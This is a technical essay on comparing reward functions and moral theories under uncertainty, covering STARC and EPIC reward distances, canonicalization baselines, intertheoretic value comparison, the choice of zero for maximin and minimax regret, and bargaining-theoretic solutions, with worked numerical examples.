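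STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances. Its canonical form has to be linear in the reward, and it must merge two reward functions exactly when they differ by shaping and redistribution. The main example is value-adjusted levelling, or VAL. Choose any policy π, and let W^π(s) be the expected return from state s onwards when the agent follows π. Then

c(r)(s, a, s') = E[r(s, a, S') + γ·W^π(S') − W^π(s)],

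with S' drawn from the transition probabilities for s and a. The averaging removes redistribution. Shaping r by Φ lowers W^π(s) by Φ(s), which cancels the bonus.

The next step divides c(r) by a norm n, which can be L1 (the sum of absolute values), L2, or the gap between the best and worst policies' returns. Dividing by that gap is a form of range normalization. Finally, a metric m measures the distance between the two rescaled functions.

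### How well the distances track regret

Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance d limits how much an agent can lose by optimizing the wrong reward function. Suppose r_2 ranks policy π_2 at least as high as π_1. Then there is a constant K, the same for all reward functions in that environment, such that

J_1(π_1) − J_1(π_2) ≤ K × (max J_1 − min J_1) × d(r_1, r_2).

A matching lower bound guarantees that, for some pair of policies, the loss is at least another fixed multiple of the same quantity. The worst-case loss, as a share of the range of returns, is therefore small if and only if the distance is small. EPIC has neither guarantee. Its regret bound scales with the size of the rewards, which can be huge even if the best and worst policies are almost equally good. EPIC can also assign a positive distance to two functions that differ only by redistribution.

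In their main experiment, Skalse and colleagues tested 223 distance measures on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. With the L2 norm throughout, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for VAL. Switching VAL to the L1 norm raised its correlation to 0.873. The norm mattered far more for EPIC's canonical form, whose correlation fell to 0.052 with norms based on the largest single reward.

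All STARC distances agree up to constant factors, so *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats the choice among them as having little importance. That is reasonable for proofs, but the choice can change what an agent does when it applies a worst-case rule to the rescaled rewards. Two norms can agree up to a constant factor while one gives V twice as much weight relative to U as the other, and doubling V changed the minimax regret choice from B to C in the five-option example.

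None of these distances provides a common scale of value. They measure how much two hypotheses disagree about which policies are better, but not whether more is at stake under one than under the other. STARC, for example, discards magnitude by design, so the distance between r and 1,000·r is 0. An agent can still use a distance to find near-duplicates among its hypotheses, much as Gleave and colleagues suggest using EPIC to cluster reward models.

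### Canonical forms computed from samples

The formulas require the reward of every relevant transition, but in large environments only samples are available. Gleave and colleagues built a reward function called Mirage to exploit this limitation. It matches the true reward except near one out-of-the-way state, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal does. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017 on transitions from random exploration and 0.00005 on an expert's transitions, yet a policy trained on it scored −30.4, compared with −5.2 for one trained on the true reward. The distance was large (0.397) only on transitions from a mixture of expert and random behaviour.

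Missing transitions also interfere with the removal of shaping. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) point out in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* that a 10-by-10 grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. They randomly shaped the same simple reward function 1,000 times and each time computed EPIC's canonical reward for one transition. The result should always be the same, and it was when the sample was complete. With about a third of the transitions missing, the results had a standard deviation of 2.84, and with 77% missing it was 7.36. Their own method gave more stable results by adding further averages to cancel the leftover potentials and relying more on transitions that resemble the observed ones.

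Nyanhongo and colleagues also object that VAL needs a value function, which can take about as much computation as learning a policy. Estimating it from samples also adds noise. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between a reward function and a shaped copy of itself, though the true distance is 0. The estimates still ranked their four test functions correctly, from the shaped copy to the negated reward at 1.71. A correct ranking is enough for choosing among learned reward functions, but a worst-case rule needs the actual numbers.

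### Every canonical form comes with a baseline

Canonicalization makes the scores independent of how someone happened to write the reward function, but it has to put the zero somewhere. For VAL we can work out where. Apart from the averaging, which changes no returns, VAL is shaping with Φ = W^π. Shaping lowers every return by the expected potential of the starting state, and the expected value of W^π(s0) is simply J(π). So the canonical return of any policy π' is

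J(π') − J(π),

and the reference policy π itself has a return of 0 under every hypothesis. Maximin applied to these rewards picks the policy with the largest guaranteed gain over π.

If π is Pareto-optimal, the earlier argument about separate shifts applies, and maximin picks π or a policy that ties with it. In the two-route example, taking north as the reference gives south canonical returns of −3 and 1, so north, with 0 and 0, wins. Taking south as the reference gives north 3 and −1, so south wins. These returns are the same for the original and the shaped r_2, so the choice no longer depends on the shaping, but it now depends on π. The STARC experiments used a uniformly random policy as π, which is convenient for measuring distances. However, an agent that also used it for maximin would judge every policy by its improvement over random behaviour, which needs a separate justification.

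EPIC's baseline is less obvious. It is the value function of an agent that acts at random in an imaginary world where every step leads to a random state. The agent's value in state s is the average reward there, r̄(s) = E[r(s, A, S')], plus the constant γ·r̄/(1 − γ), where r̄ is the average reward overall. Shaping with this value function adds γ·r̄(s') − r̄(s) − γ·r̄ to the reward, which is EPIC's correction. Because the baseline comes from an imaginary world, the real agent may have no policy that scores 0 under EPIC's canonical form.

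Another example comes from work on inferring rewards from behaviour. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) assumes an expert who picks better actions more often, as if maximizing return plus a bonus for randomness. A simple reward function that fits such an expert is the logarithm of the expert's probability of taking each action. Under this function, the expert's expected reward exactly offsets the bonus, for a total of 0, and no other policy can do better. If an agent learns one such function from each of several experts, the best total under every function is 0. Applying maximin to these totals is therefore the same as using minimax regret, which the agent's designer may not have intended.

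Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, apply canonicalization directly to maximin. Their agent trains against an adversary that searches a set of reward functions for the worst one. Noise makes an ordinary adversary waste effort on changes that only reshape the reward. They prove that replacing every reward function in the set with its canonical form does not change any policy's worst-case return. The proof relies on the convention, which they adopt "without loss of generality", that the potential is 0 at the start.

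The choice of what to subtract from a reward function makes no difference when there is only one, but with several it can change which policy maximin picks. In an example from Liu, Summa and colleagues, two actions lead to the same state, and their rewards can each lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If there are no later rewards, every policy has a worst case of 0. Subtracting the second action's reward from both gives the first action a worst case of −1 and leaves the second's at 0, so maximin picks the second. Subtracting the average of the two rewards instead gives each action a worst case of −0.5, and maximin picks a coin flip between them, which guarantees 0. They present both canonical forms as equally available choices.

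With the convention in place, canonicalization removes only shaping that leaves every return unchanged. In simulated walking under perturbed rewards, their canonical form scored −188, compared with −260 for the same training without canonicalization and −199 for a canonical form based on L2. Canonicalization doesn't change the worst-case problem, so these gains come from an easier search.

An agent can likewise separate the two steps, first removing potentials that are 0 at the start and then choosing each hypothesis's zero explicitly. Liu and colleagues made this choice explicit in their work on correlated proxies, where they subtracted the proxy's return under a trusted reference policy and divided by its standard deviation. Keeping the steps separate also protects any information in the original zero. If a designer used 0 to mean that nobody comes to harm, subtracting W^π erases that meaning,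 and the agent loses a level comparison that might have been justified.

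## Looking for a real common scale before imposing one

An agent needs a convention for scaling its hypotheses only if nothing already puts them on a common scale. If it has reason to think that a loss of 3 under U is more serious than a loss of 2 under V, it should use that information rather than override it with a normalization. Many philosophers doubt that such information exists for moral theories. They usually raise this doubt as an objection to maximizing expected value, but minimax regret needs the same comparisons of units, and maximin needs comparisons of levels.

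### The sceptical arguments

James Hudson, Edward Gracely, John Broome, Brian Hedden, and Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman have raised doubts about comparing values across moral theories. Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, illustrates the problem with an agent who can kill one person to save five. She divides her credence equally between classical utilitarianism, which requires her to kill, and an absolutist theory that forbids it. If someone claimed that she should kill only to save at least seven people, it would be hard to see why the threshold should be seven instead of six or twelve, since neither theory contains an exchange rate between its values and the other's.

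This argument is strongest for theories with nothing in common, such as one on which only happiness matters and one on which only virtue matters. It applies to levels as well as units. If neither theory determines how much virtue is worth a given amount of happiness, neither determines whether a happy outcome is better according to the first theory than a virtuous outcome is according to the second.

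A more ambitious argument starts from the fact that the zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary. If a theory is only a set of preferences over options and lotteries, no fact about two theories could determine how their numbers relate, which would rule out both kinds of comparison for every pair. But moral theories also explain why some options are better than others, and a comparison might be based on those explanations. The argument works better for reward functions inferred from behaviour, which come without explanations.

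With average and total utilitarianism, the difficulty is instead that there are too many plausible exchange rates. Average utilitarianism ranks outcomes by average wellbeing, and total utilitarianism ranks them by the sum. Suppose a government can keep its population at 1,000 people with a wellbeing of 10 each, or let it grow to 4,000 people with 5 each. Keeping the population at 1,000 gives an average of 10 and a total of 10,000, while growth gives an average of 5 and a total of 20,000.

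In a population of fixed size, the theories agree about everything, including which gains are twice as large as others, so it is natural to match their scales there. For a population of n, this means multiplying every average by n, but each n gives a different exchange rate. In the table, the first number in each pair is the rescaled average and the second is the total.

| Population at which the scales match | Keep | Grow | Maximin picks | Minimax regret picks |
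|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10; 10,000 | 5; 20,000 | Keep | Grow |
| 1,000 | 10,000; 10,000 | 5,000; 20,000 | Keep | Grow |
| 4,000 | 40,000; 10,000 | 20,000; 20,000 | Grow | Keep |

Both rules are tied at a matching population of 2,000 and change their choice there, and they disagree at every other population. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli once proposed that when two theories agree on the ratios of differences among some options, we should treat the differences themselves as equal. According to Tarsney, Sepielli later abandoned this proposal because different sets of options can give inconsistent comparisons, as populations of 1,000 and 4,000 do here.

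The zero is less of a problem for this pair. A population with an average wellbeing of 0 also has a total of 0, whatever its size, so if wellbeing has a meaningful zero, the theories arguably share one. Their values are then on ratio scales with separate units, so the agent can use relative regret. But relative regret gives a tie, because each option achieves only half of the best available value under one of the theories.

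### Whether some incomparable pairs are a problem for all

The case of average and total utilitarianism shows at most that a few pairs of theories lack a precise exchange rate. Tarsney argues that incomparability between some theories is no reason to stop comparing others. He notes that incomparability also arises without moral uncertainty. For example, someone who regards patriotic and family obligations as incomparable might have to choose between volunteering for a war of national defence and looking after a sick relative. It would be absurd to conclude from this that investors cannot compare expected financial returns.

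Tarsney credits MacAskill with pointing out that if an agent has even a tiny credence that incomparable values are at stake, the expected value of its options will generally be undefined. Tarsney replies that an investor with a similar credence faces the same problem, so it is a problem for decision theory generally. Maximin also has trouble with incomparable values, because if one hypothesis in the set cannot be placed on the common scale, there may be no fact about which score is lowest. Giving that hypothesis a low credence does not help, since maximin ignores credences.

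Tarsney tentatively suggests dividing theories into "comparability classes", whose members have enough in common to be compared quantitatively, and using another procedure between classes. He concedes that these classes might be "few, small, and far between". An agent using a worst-case rule could similarly find the worst score or regret within each class, then use rankings to choose between the resulting verdicts.

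Refusing to make any comparisons can also cause problems. Gustafsson had earlier defended, with Torpman, the rule of following the theory one finds most credible. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, he argues that this rule can prescribe a series of choices that is worse in expectation according to every theory the agent takes seriously. He finds the same problem with other ways of avoiding comparisons, including the Borda rule and variance normalization.

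### Using what the hypotheses share

Tarsney's own method is to look for something that the theories agree about and use it to match their scales. His example is Clara, who is certain that pleasure is valuable but unsure whether beauty is valuable in itself. She divides her credence between hedonism, on which only pleasure counts, and a pluralist theory on which both count. A hedon is a unit of pleasure, and an aestheton is the amount of beauty that the pluralist theory treats as equal in value to one hedon. If p is her credence in hedonism, the expected value of an option is

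hedons + (1 − p) × aesthetons.

For this to work, the theories have to agree not only that pleasure is valuable but also on how valuable it is. Tarsney describes a version of Clara who accepts hedonism only if there are moral facts independent of our attitudes, and pluralism only if morality consists in pursuing whatever we happen to value. Both theories still count pleasure as a good, but there is no obvious reason to think they give a hedon the same value.

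Where the agreement is real, it can also connect theories that have no good in common. A theory on which only pleasure matters and a theory on which only knowledge matters become comparable if Clara also takes seriously a third theory that values both, because that theory includes an exchange rate between pleasure and knowledge. If she has several such theories, their exchange rates need to be consistent.

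Clara's formula doesn't need a common zero, but maximin does. Suppose she can fund either a funfair that produces 10 hedons and no beauty, or a concert that produces 6 hedons and 9 aesthetons. The funfair scores 10 on both hedonism and pluralism, while the concert scores 6 on hedonism and 15 on pluralism. She would choose the concert under minimax regret, because its largest regret is 4 and the funfair's is 5. She would choose the funfair under maximin, because its worst score is 10 and the concert's is 6.

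With this zero, pluralism has no effect on what maximin selects. Beauty can only add to an option's score, so the hedonist score is always the lowest or tied for lowest. Maximin will likewise follow the theory with the shortest list of goods in any set of theories that share some goods and differ only in which others they include.

Clara might instead regard a world without beauty as impoverished, and count each of the 9 available aesthetons as a loss if it is missing. This subtracts 9 from every pluralist score, leaving 1 for the funfair and 6 for the concert. The pluralist preferences are unchanged, but maximin now picks the concert. Agreement about the value of a hedon therefore gives Clara only a common unit. To get a common zero, she also needs to claim that an outcome without beauty is equally good on both theories.

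The earlier lava example has the same structure, with harms in place of goods. If Alice's candidate reward functions agree about the target, the dirt and the grass, these shared rewards provide a common unit. It is then natural to assume that a route avoiding lava is equally good under all of them. On that assumption, no route scores higher under a candidate that penalizes lava than under the candidate with no penalty, so maximin chooses the route that does best under the harshest penalty in the set.

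Sometimes the content that theories share only narrows the exchange rate to a range. Another of Tarsney's agents, Simone, is unsure whether to accept utilitarianism or a theory that gives people below a certain level of wellbeing twice as much weight as people above it. The second theory might give the badly off more weight than utilitarianism does, perhaps because it adds a concern for fairness, or it might give the better off less. If the theory's explanation doesn't settle this, Simone can still suppose that it gives the badly off r times their weight under utilitarianism, where r is between 1 and 2, and the better off r/2 times theirs.

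This is often enough for minimax regret. Suppose Simone can give the badly off a gain of 4 or the better off a gain of 5. Helping the badly off has a regret of 1 under utilitarianism, while helping the better off has a regret of 4r − 2.5r = 1.5r under the other theory, which is at least 1.5 for any permitted r. So she should help the badly off. If the gains are 5 and 7 instead, the regrets are 2 and 1.5r, and the choice depends on whether r is above 4/3.

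Shared principles can also guide a choice without providing a common scale. Tarsney imagines a deontologist, David, who is unsure which moral theory is right. All the theories he considers treat an absolute prohibition as binding when it is more likely than not to apply. David can kill Thomas to stop him from killing ten innocent people. Suppose he is 80% sure that Thomas is an innocent threat and 60% sure that killing innocent threats is forbidden. If these are independent, the probability that the prohibition applies is 48%, so he may kill Thomas. This method requires credences, so it doesn't help an agent that chose a worst-case rule because it had no credences.

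### Inferring or constructing the comparison

MacAskill has defended a more metaphysical answer to the sceptics, which compares choiceworthiness to electric charge. The unit of charge is arbitrary, but it is still a fact that one object has more charge than another. If options similarly have objective amounts of choiceworthiness, both levels and units are comparable. Two theories could then have the same preferences even though everything matters twice as much on one of them, and MacAskill and colleagues defend the possibility of such "amplified" theories. The comparisons would then be meaningful, but the agent would still need a way to find out what they are.

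The philosopher Jacob Ross suggests inferring comparisons between theories from judgments about particular choices. Suppose the agent in the killing case is confident that seven is the right threshold. If killing would save n people, refusing has a regret of n − 1 lives under utilitarianism. With equal credences, both expected value and minimax regret favour killing when n − 1 is greater than the wrongness of killing, measured in lives. A threshold of seven therefore implies that this wrongness is equivalent to between five and six lives. Tarsney objects that Ross's method doesn't explain why killing should be equivalent to that many lives.

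A constructivist can answer that no further explanation is needed. On this view, comparisons are the outcome of ideal deliberation about what an agent ought to do given its uncertainty, and they do not exist independently of uncertain agents. But judgments like the one about seven lives provide only a unit. Adding 100 to every score on the absolutist theory would not change the threshold under either expected value or minimax regret. To infer a zero, the agent would need direct judgments about levels, or judgments about which option a maximin agent ought to choose. Judgments about maximin choices could help the agent extend maximin from easy cases to hard ones, but they could hardly be its reason for adopting maximin.

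In her 2020 proposal, Jennifer Rose Carr tries to avoid comparing theories by starting instead with an agent's credences about a single function, which she describes as the genuine moral utility function, whatever it is. The agent might be unsure whether an act is acceptable but unremarkable, wrong but not evil, or monstrous. It defines these possibilities relative to one another, so they are on one scale from the start. If the agent can do this, it has a common zero as well as a common unit, because "acceptable" and "monstrous" describe levels of moral utility.

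Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty Without Unjustified Value Comparison*, objects that the agent still has to justify using one scale. He imagines someone unsure whether to follow Peter Singer or W. D. Ross on eating fish. This person finds a blog post in which Singer recommends maximizing one function and an old manuscript in which Ross recommends another. The person can now compare the functions without considering the theories, but still has no reason to think that the functions use the same unit. Aboodi suspects that this is typical when uncertainty comes from trusting experts who disagree.

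In his more favourable case, Inti is unsure whether to eat a fish because her own intuitions conflict. She gives morally neutral actions, such as leaning slightly to the left, a value of 0. If animal suffering is negligible compared with human concerns, eating the fish is worth 1 and avoiding it is worth −1. She then holds the scale fixed and supposes that animal suffering matters as much as human suffering. Avoiding the fish is still worth −1, because her evidence supports treating a frustrated craving as equally bad on both hypotheses, but eating it is now worth −6.

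With equal credences, avoiding the fish has an expected value of −1 and eating it −2.5. Avoiding it is also better under maximin, with a worst score of −1 against −6, and under minimax regret, with a largest regret of 2 against 5. Inti's scale has a zero because she uses the same neutral actions throughout, and avoiding the fish scores −1 under both hypotheses, which is the kind of shared content Tarsney relies on. Aboodi points out that it would make no difference if she thought of her two hypotheses as theories. The scores are comparable because she built both hypotheses herself on one scale.

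### Theories without precise numbers

In *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, Carr doubts that an entirely ordinal theory, one that only ranks options, is credible. Such a theory could rank donating $5,000 to a malaria charity above donating $4,999, and both above bombing a school, but it could not imply that the gap between donating $4,999 and bombing a school is much bigger than the gap between the two donations. She finds it more plausible that some theories have incomplete numerical structure, and she represents such a theory by a set of utility functions, each an acceptable way to make it precise.

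An agent that is unsure between two such theories then has to decide which functions to pair. In one of Carr's examples, the theories are equally likely and each has two acceptable functions.

| | Theory 1, first function | Theory 1, second function | Theory 2, first function | Theory 2, second function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 14 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Option B | 8 | 0 | 4 | 12 |

A rule called Γ-maximin computes each option's expected value for every permitted pair of functions and picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest. If we pair the two theories' first functions with each other, and likewise their second functions, A has expected values of 8 and 5 and B has 6 both times, so the rule picks B. If we instead pair each theory's first function with the other's second, A has 10 and 3 and B has 10 and 2, so the rule picks A. Carr worries that nothing in morality seems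 to correspond to these pairings.

Allowing every pairing avoids an arbitrary selection, but it can discard real information. Two imprecise theories may agree entirely about the value of self-realization, while only one also values happiness. A happy outcome is definitely better on that theory than on the other, even if their ranges of scores overlap, yet some pairings would reverse this comparison. Carr prefers that the agent form hypotheses about how the options compare, as in her earlier proposal, rather than first describe complete theories and then try to connect them.

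Maximin and minimax regret avoid the pairing problem if the agent applies them directly to all four functions, because they never average across theories. Option A has a worst score of 2 and B a worst score of 0, while the largest regret is 6 for both. But the functions still have to be on a common scale, and neither rule can handle purely ordinal theories. The set of functions representing such a theory has no upper or lower bounds, so no option has a lowest score.

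### Measuring every hypothesis against the same good

An agent can also make hypotheses comparable by converting the utilities they assign into amounts of one good, such as money. The certainty equivalent of a gamble with uncertain payoff X, under a utility function u, is the sure amount c that is as good as the gamble, so u(c) = E[u(X)]. Replacing u with a·u + b changes both sides in the same way, so c stays the same. The agent can therefore compute each option's certainty equivalent under every hypothesis and choose the option whose lowest certainty equivalent is highest. The economists Simone Cerreia-Vioglio, David Dillenberger and Pietro Ortoleva call this rule cautious expected utility.

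Armbruster and Delage study this approach in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete*. Their agent knows only some facts about the right utility function, such as that it is risk-averse or favours particular gambles over others. They compare the approach with the more obvious one of setting u(a) = 0 and u(b) = 1 for every candidate function, where a and b are fixed amounts of money, and maximizing the worst expected utility.

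Suppose an adviser is choosing for a client between a sure $40 and a gamble with equal chances of $0 and $100. The client's utility of x dollars is either linear, x/100, or proportional to the square root, √x/10. Both functions assign 0 to $0 and 1 to $100.

| | Linear | Square root | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility of the gamble | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Expected utility of $40 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
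| Certainty equivalent of the gamble | $50 | $25 | $25 |
| Certainty equivalent of $40 | $40 | $40 | $40 |

Maximizing the worst expected utility selects the gamble, even though the adviser was worried that the client might dislike risk. This happens because the normalization implicitly compares each option with a lottery between a and b. When u(a) = 0 and u(b) = 1, an expected utility of 0.4 means the option is exactly as good as a 40% chance of b and a 60% chance of a. A more risk-averse client dislikes that lottery too, so a sure $40 is more attractive by comparison and gets a higher score. The sure payment's worst case therefore can't come from the hypothesis that the client is more risk-averse.

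The effect is more dramatic if the adviser knows only that the client isn't risk-seeking. Every candidate function is then concave, meaning that its graph never dips below a straight line drawn between two of its points. Between a and b, this implies

u(x) ≥ (x − a)/(b − a),

and the linear function makes the two sides equal. The lowest expected utility of any gamble on payoffs between a and b is therefore (E[X] − a)/(b − a). Maximizing it is the same as maximizing expected money, so a rule meant to guard against the worst candidate behaves as if the client were indifferent to risk.

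Certainty equivalents lead to the opposite extreme. A risk-averse client's utility function could rise steeply until just above the gamble's worst payoff and be almost flat after that. Even a small chance of the worst payoff would then outweigh the chance of a much larger one, so the certainty equivalent would be close to the worst payoff. A sharper bend would bring it as close as we like. If we know only that the client is risk averse, the rule therefore ranks gambles by their worst payoffs. The example's gamble would count as $0, even if the chance of getting $100 were 99%. This at least errs toward caution, as intended, and learning more about the client's preferences would make it less extreme.

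The same method extends to moral theories and reward functions. The agent picks a reference situation and a good as a yardstick, then asks how much of that good it would have to add to or remove from the situation to match each option's value. This sets both a zero and a unit, but it assumes that equal amounts of the yardstick are equally valuable under every hypothesis. In Clara's case, the theories agree about pleasure, so hedons are a justified yardstick and reproduce her original scores. With average and total utilitarianism, an extra unit of wellbeing for everyone could serve as the yardstick, but its meaning would depend on how many people were in the reference situation.

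The method works badly when the yardstick has very little value under one hypothesis. Suppose the reference for the five options is a past situation, no longer available, that scores 5 under U and 9 under V. If one unit of the yardstick is worth 1 under U but only 0.05 under V, rescaling makes each difference from the reference 20 times as large under V.

| Option | Yardstick amount under U | Yardstick amount under V | Worst |
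|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −180 | −180 |
| B | 2 | −60 | −60 |
| C | 0 | −20 | −20 |
| D | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| E | −5 | 20 | −5 |

Maximin picks D. If the yardstick were also worth 1 under V, the amounts under V would be −9, −3, −1, 0 and 1, and maximin would pick C. As the yardstick's value under V falls towards zero, maximin effectively rules out every option that V ranks below the reference, however small the shortfall, and V stops mattering for options it ranks above the reference. Minimax regret picks E, as it did earlier when we multiplied V by 20. If the yardstick has no value under V, most options have no equivalent amount.

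## Choosing where zero lies

If the hypotheses share no real zero, a maximin agent has to impose one. The usual method is to pick a reference point and subtract its value from every score:

g_i(x) = u_i(x) − z_i,

where z_i is the value of the reference point under hypothesis i. The reference point then scores 0 under every hypothesis, and each option's score becomes a gain or a loss relative to it. Maximin selects the option whose smallest gain is largest, so choosing a zero means choosing what to compare the options with. Minimax regret has this choice built in, because its zero is each hypothesis's best feasible value.

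### The candidates

The table shows the running example under five choices of zero, assuming for now that U and V share a unit. S is an additional option that scores 4 under both hypotheses.

| Reference point | Value under U and V | What maximin protects | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst option under each hypothesis | 0; 0 | Distance from each hypothesis's worst outcome | B |
| Average of A to E | 4.6; 6.6 | Improvement on a random pick | C |
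| Status quo, if it is D | 1; 9 | Improvement on how things are now | D |
| Default action, if it is S | 4; 4 | Improvement on what happens if the agent does nothing | B |
| Coin flip between A and E | 5; 5 | Improvement on letting one hypothesis, picked by chance, decide | B |

Setting zero at the worst option makes sense if the main aim is to stay far from disaster on every view, but it means that an option nobody would choose can set the zero. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, describe a grant-maker who has four applications and is unsure whether to count all sentient creatures or only humans. Cash transfers score 10 on either view. Vegan leaflets score 20 if all sentient creatures count and 0 if only humans do. On the same two views, eradicating a disease that harms humans and some animals scores 15 and 9, and migraine research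 that injects rats with random chemicals scores −50 and 0.

If we assume those numbers share a common unit and consider only the first three applications, the zero is 10 under the all-species view and 0 under the humans-only view. Maximin selects the disease project, which has gains of 5 and 9 respectively. Adding the rat experiments lowers the all-species zero to −50. Each of the first three applications then gains at least 60 under that view, so the humans-only view alone determines the choice, and maximin switches to cash transfers. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard such a change as clearly wrong and suggest setting each zero at the worst value among Pareto-optimal options, which excludes the rat experiments.

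The average option represents an agent that picks at random, and z-scores also use it as zero. This zero depends on how we list the options. If we split A into three equivalent versions, the averages become about 6.1 and 4.7, and maximin picks B instead of C. For a robot, the natural counterpart is a random policy, which may be so bad that a guaranteed improvement on it is worth little.

A default action is a more practical baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) defines the effect of an action a in state s as Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅), where Q_i is the expected return under value function i and ∅ means doing nothing, so inaction always scores 0.

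The coin flip is an example of what Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the random dictator point, a lottery that gives each hypothesis's favourite option a probability equal to the agent's credence in that hypothesis. With credence p in U, the lottery is worth 10p under U and 10(1 − p) under V. If zero is set there, maximin picks A if p is above 85%, B between 45% and 85%, C between 15% and 45%, D between 5% and 15%, and E below that. This choice of zero is unusual because it lets credences influence a rule that otherwise ignores them.

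### Why maximin rarely leaves a feasible baseline

If the baseline b is a feasible, Pareto-optimal status quo, maximin always keeps it. The worst score of b is 0, so maximin ranks another option above b only if that option scores above 0, and so beats b, under every hypothesis. No such option exists when b is Pareto-optimal, and by the earlier argument about separate shifts, only an option with the same value as b under every hypothesis can tie with it.

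With D as the baseline, we subtract 1 from the U scores and 9 from the V scores. This has the same effect on the choice as lowering V by 8, which, as shown earlier, makes maximin select D. Maximin selects D even though switching to C would gain 4 under U and lose only 1 under V.

The result depends on which options are feasible. If the agent can choose by lottery, D is no longer Pareto-optimal. A lottery with a 2/7 chance of C and a 5/7 chance of E scores 3/7 higher than D under both hypotheses, and maximin selects the lottery.

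The result also depends on the set of hypotheses, since each extra one can block more moves away from the baseline. If the set contains a function and its exact negative, no option can beat the baseline under both, so the agent stays at the baseline whatever the other hypotheses imply.

The choice of units doesn't affect whether an option beats the baseline under every hypothesis, because multiplying by a positive number never turns a gain into a loss. But if several options beat the baseline under every hypothesis, the units can determine which one is chosen. This happens when S is the baseline.

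| Option | Gain under U | Gain under V | Worst gain | Worst gain with V multiplied by 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | −4 | −4 | −1 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| C | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| D | −3 | 5 | −3 | −3 |
| E | −4 | 6 | −4 | −4 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The baseline rules out A, D and E in any units, since each is worse than S under one hypothesis. Maximin picks B with the original units, but C if we multiply V by a factor below 0.5, such as 0.25. An agent with a baseline therefore still needs a common unit, though its choice of unit can do less damage than it could without the baseline.

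### Comparing with the baseline scenario by scenario

The same issue arises in research on uncertain facts. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies how to decide who should get a treatment such as job training when the available data may mislead. Workers who enrolled in the past may have been more motivated, so the data give only a range for the effect of training. One of the paper's rules maximizes worst-case welfare, and the other maximizes the worst-case improvement over treating nobody.

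Suppose a worker would earn between $25,000 and $29,000 with training and between $24,000 and $27,000 without it. The first rule compares the two lower figures and recommends training. The second, the improvement rule, takes no training as the baseline and recommends against training, because the worker might earn $2,000 less with it. If training everyone were the baseline, the improvement rule would recommend training, because the worker might earn $5,000 less without it. Minimax regret also recommends training, whose largest possible regret is $2,000, compared with $5,000 for no training. Jin and colleagues describe the improvement rule as the more conservative of their two, but the option it favors depends on the baseline.

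The comparison has to use the same scenario on both sides, so subtracting the baseline's lowest or highest value from everything would not be enough. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) describes a baseline policy that makes a mistake in a well-understood state but acts optimally in an uncertain one. The optimal policy corrects the mistake and behaves the same way in the uncertain state. The optimal policy's return could be as low as −9 and the baseline's as high as 10, so comparing those two numbers would lead an agent to reject a sure improvement. In the job-training example, by contrast, comparing the lowest figure with the highest is correct because both can occur in the same scenario.

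### Zeros from bargaining theory

Bargaining theory studies how people should divide the gains from an agreement. Each possible agreement gives each person some utility, and the disagreement point d gives the utilities they receive if they fail to agree. We can replace the people with value hypotheses and use each hypothesis's utility at d as its zero.

The egalitarian solution starts at d and raises everyone's utility by the same amount until no further equal increase is feasible. *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (Kalai, 1977) characterizes it with axioms. It is closely related to maximin, because if the agent can trade gains under one hypothesis for gains under another, for instance with lotteries, the smallest gain is largest when the gains are equal. With S as the disagreement point, the egalitarian solution is a 75% chance of B and a 25% chance of C, which gains 2.5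 under both hypotheses.

The solution of Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, equalizes proportions instead:

1. Keep only the options and lotteries that are at least as good as d under every hypothesis.
2. Among these, find the largest possible gain under each hypothesis.
3. Starting from d, give every hypothesis the same fraction of its largest possible gain, and raise that fraction as far as possible.

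In the example, the largest possible gain under U is 4, from a lottery between A and B that keeps V at 4. The largest possible gain under V is 4.4, from a lottery between C and E that keeps U at 4. A lottery with a 69% chance of B and a 31% chance of C achieves about 60% of the largest possible gain under each hypothesis, which is the highest fraction achievable under both at once.

If we multiply V by 0.25, the egalitarian solution changes to choosing C with certainty, because equal numerical gains now require a much larger real gain under V. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution stays the same, since the multiplier scales V's actual gain and its largest possible gain equally. It works like maximin with a unit set by the options. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, accordingly classes the egalitarian solution with those that assume comparable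 utilities, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution with those that don't.

Rachmilevitch also discusses the equal-loss solution, which equalizes shortfalls from the ideal point of step 2 and so resembles minimax regret. He cites a theorem that, for two parties, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the only one that is unaffected by shifting or rescaling each party's utilities separately and always gives each party at least the smaller of its egalitarian and equal-loss payoffs. An agent who has two hypotheses and doesn't know the right exchange rate between them could find this attractive, because the guarantee holds at every exchange rate. With three or more parties, the equal-loss solution may not exist.

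Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply bargaining to moral theories, but they set both of these solutions aside in favour of a version of John Nash's. It maximizes the product of the gains, with each gain raised to the power of the agent's credence in that theory:

(u_1(x) − d_1)^(p_1) × (u_2(x) − d_2)^(p_2) × …

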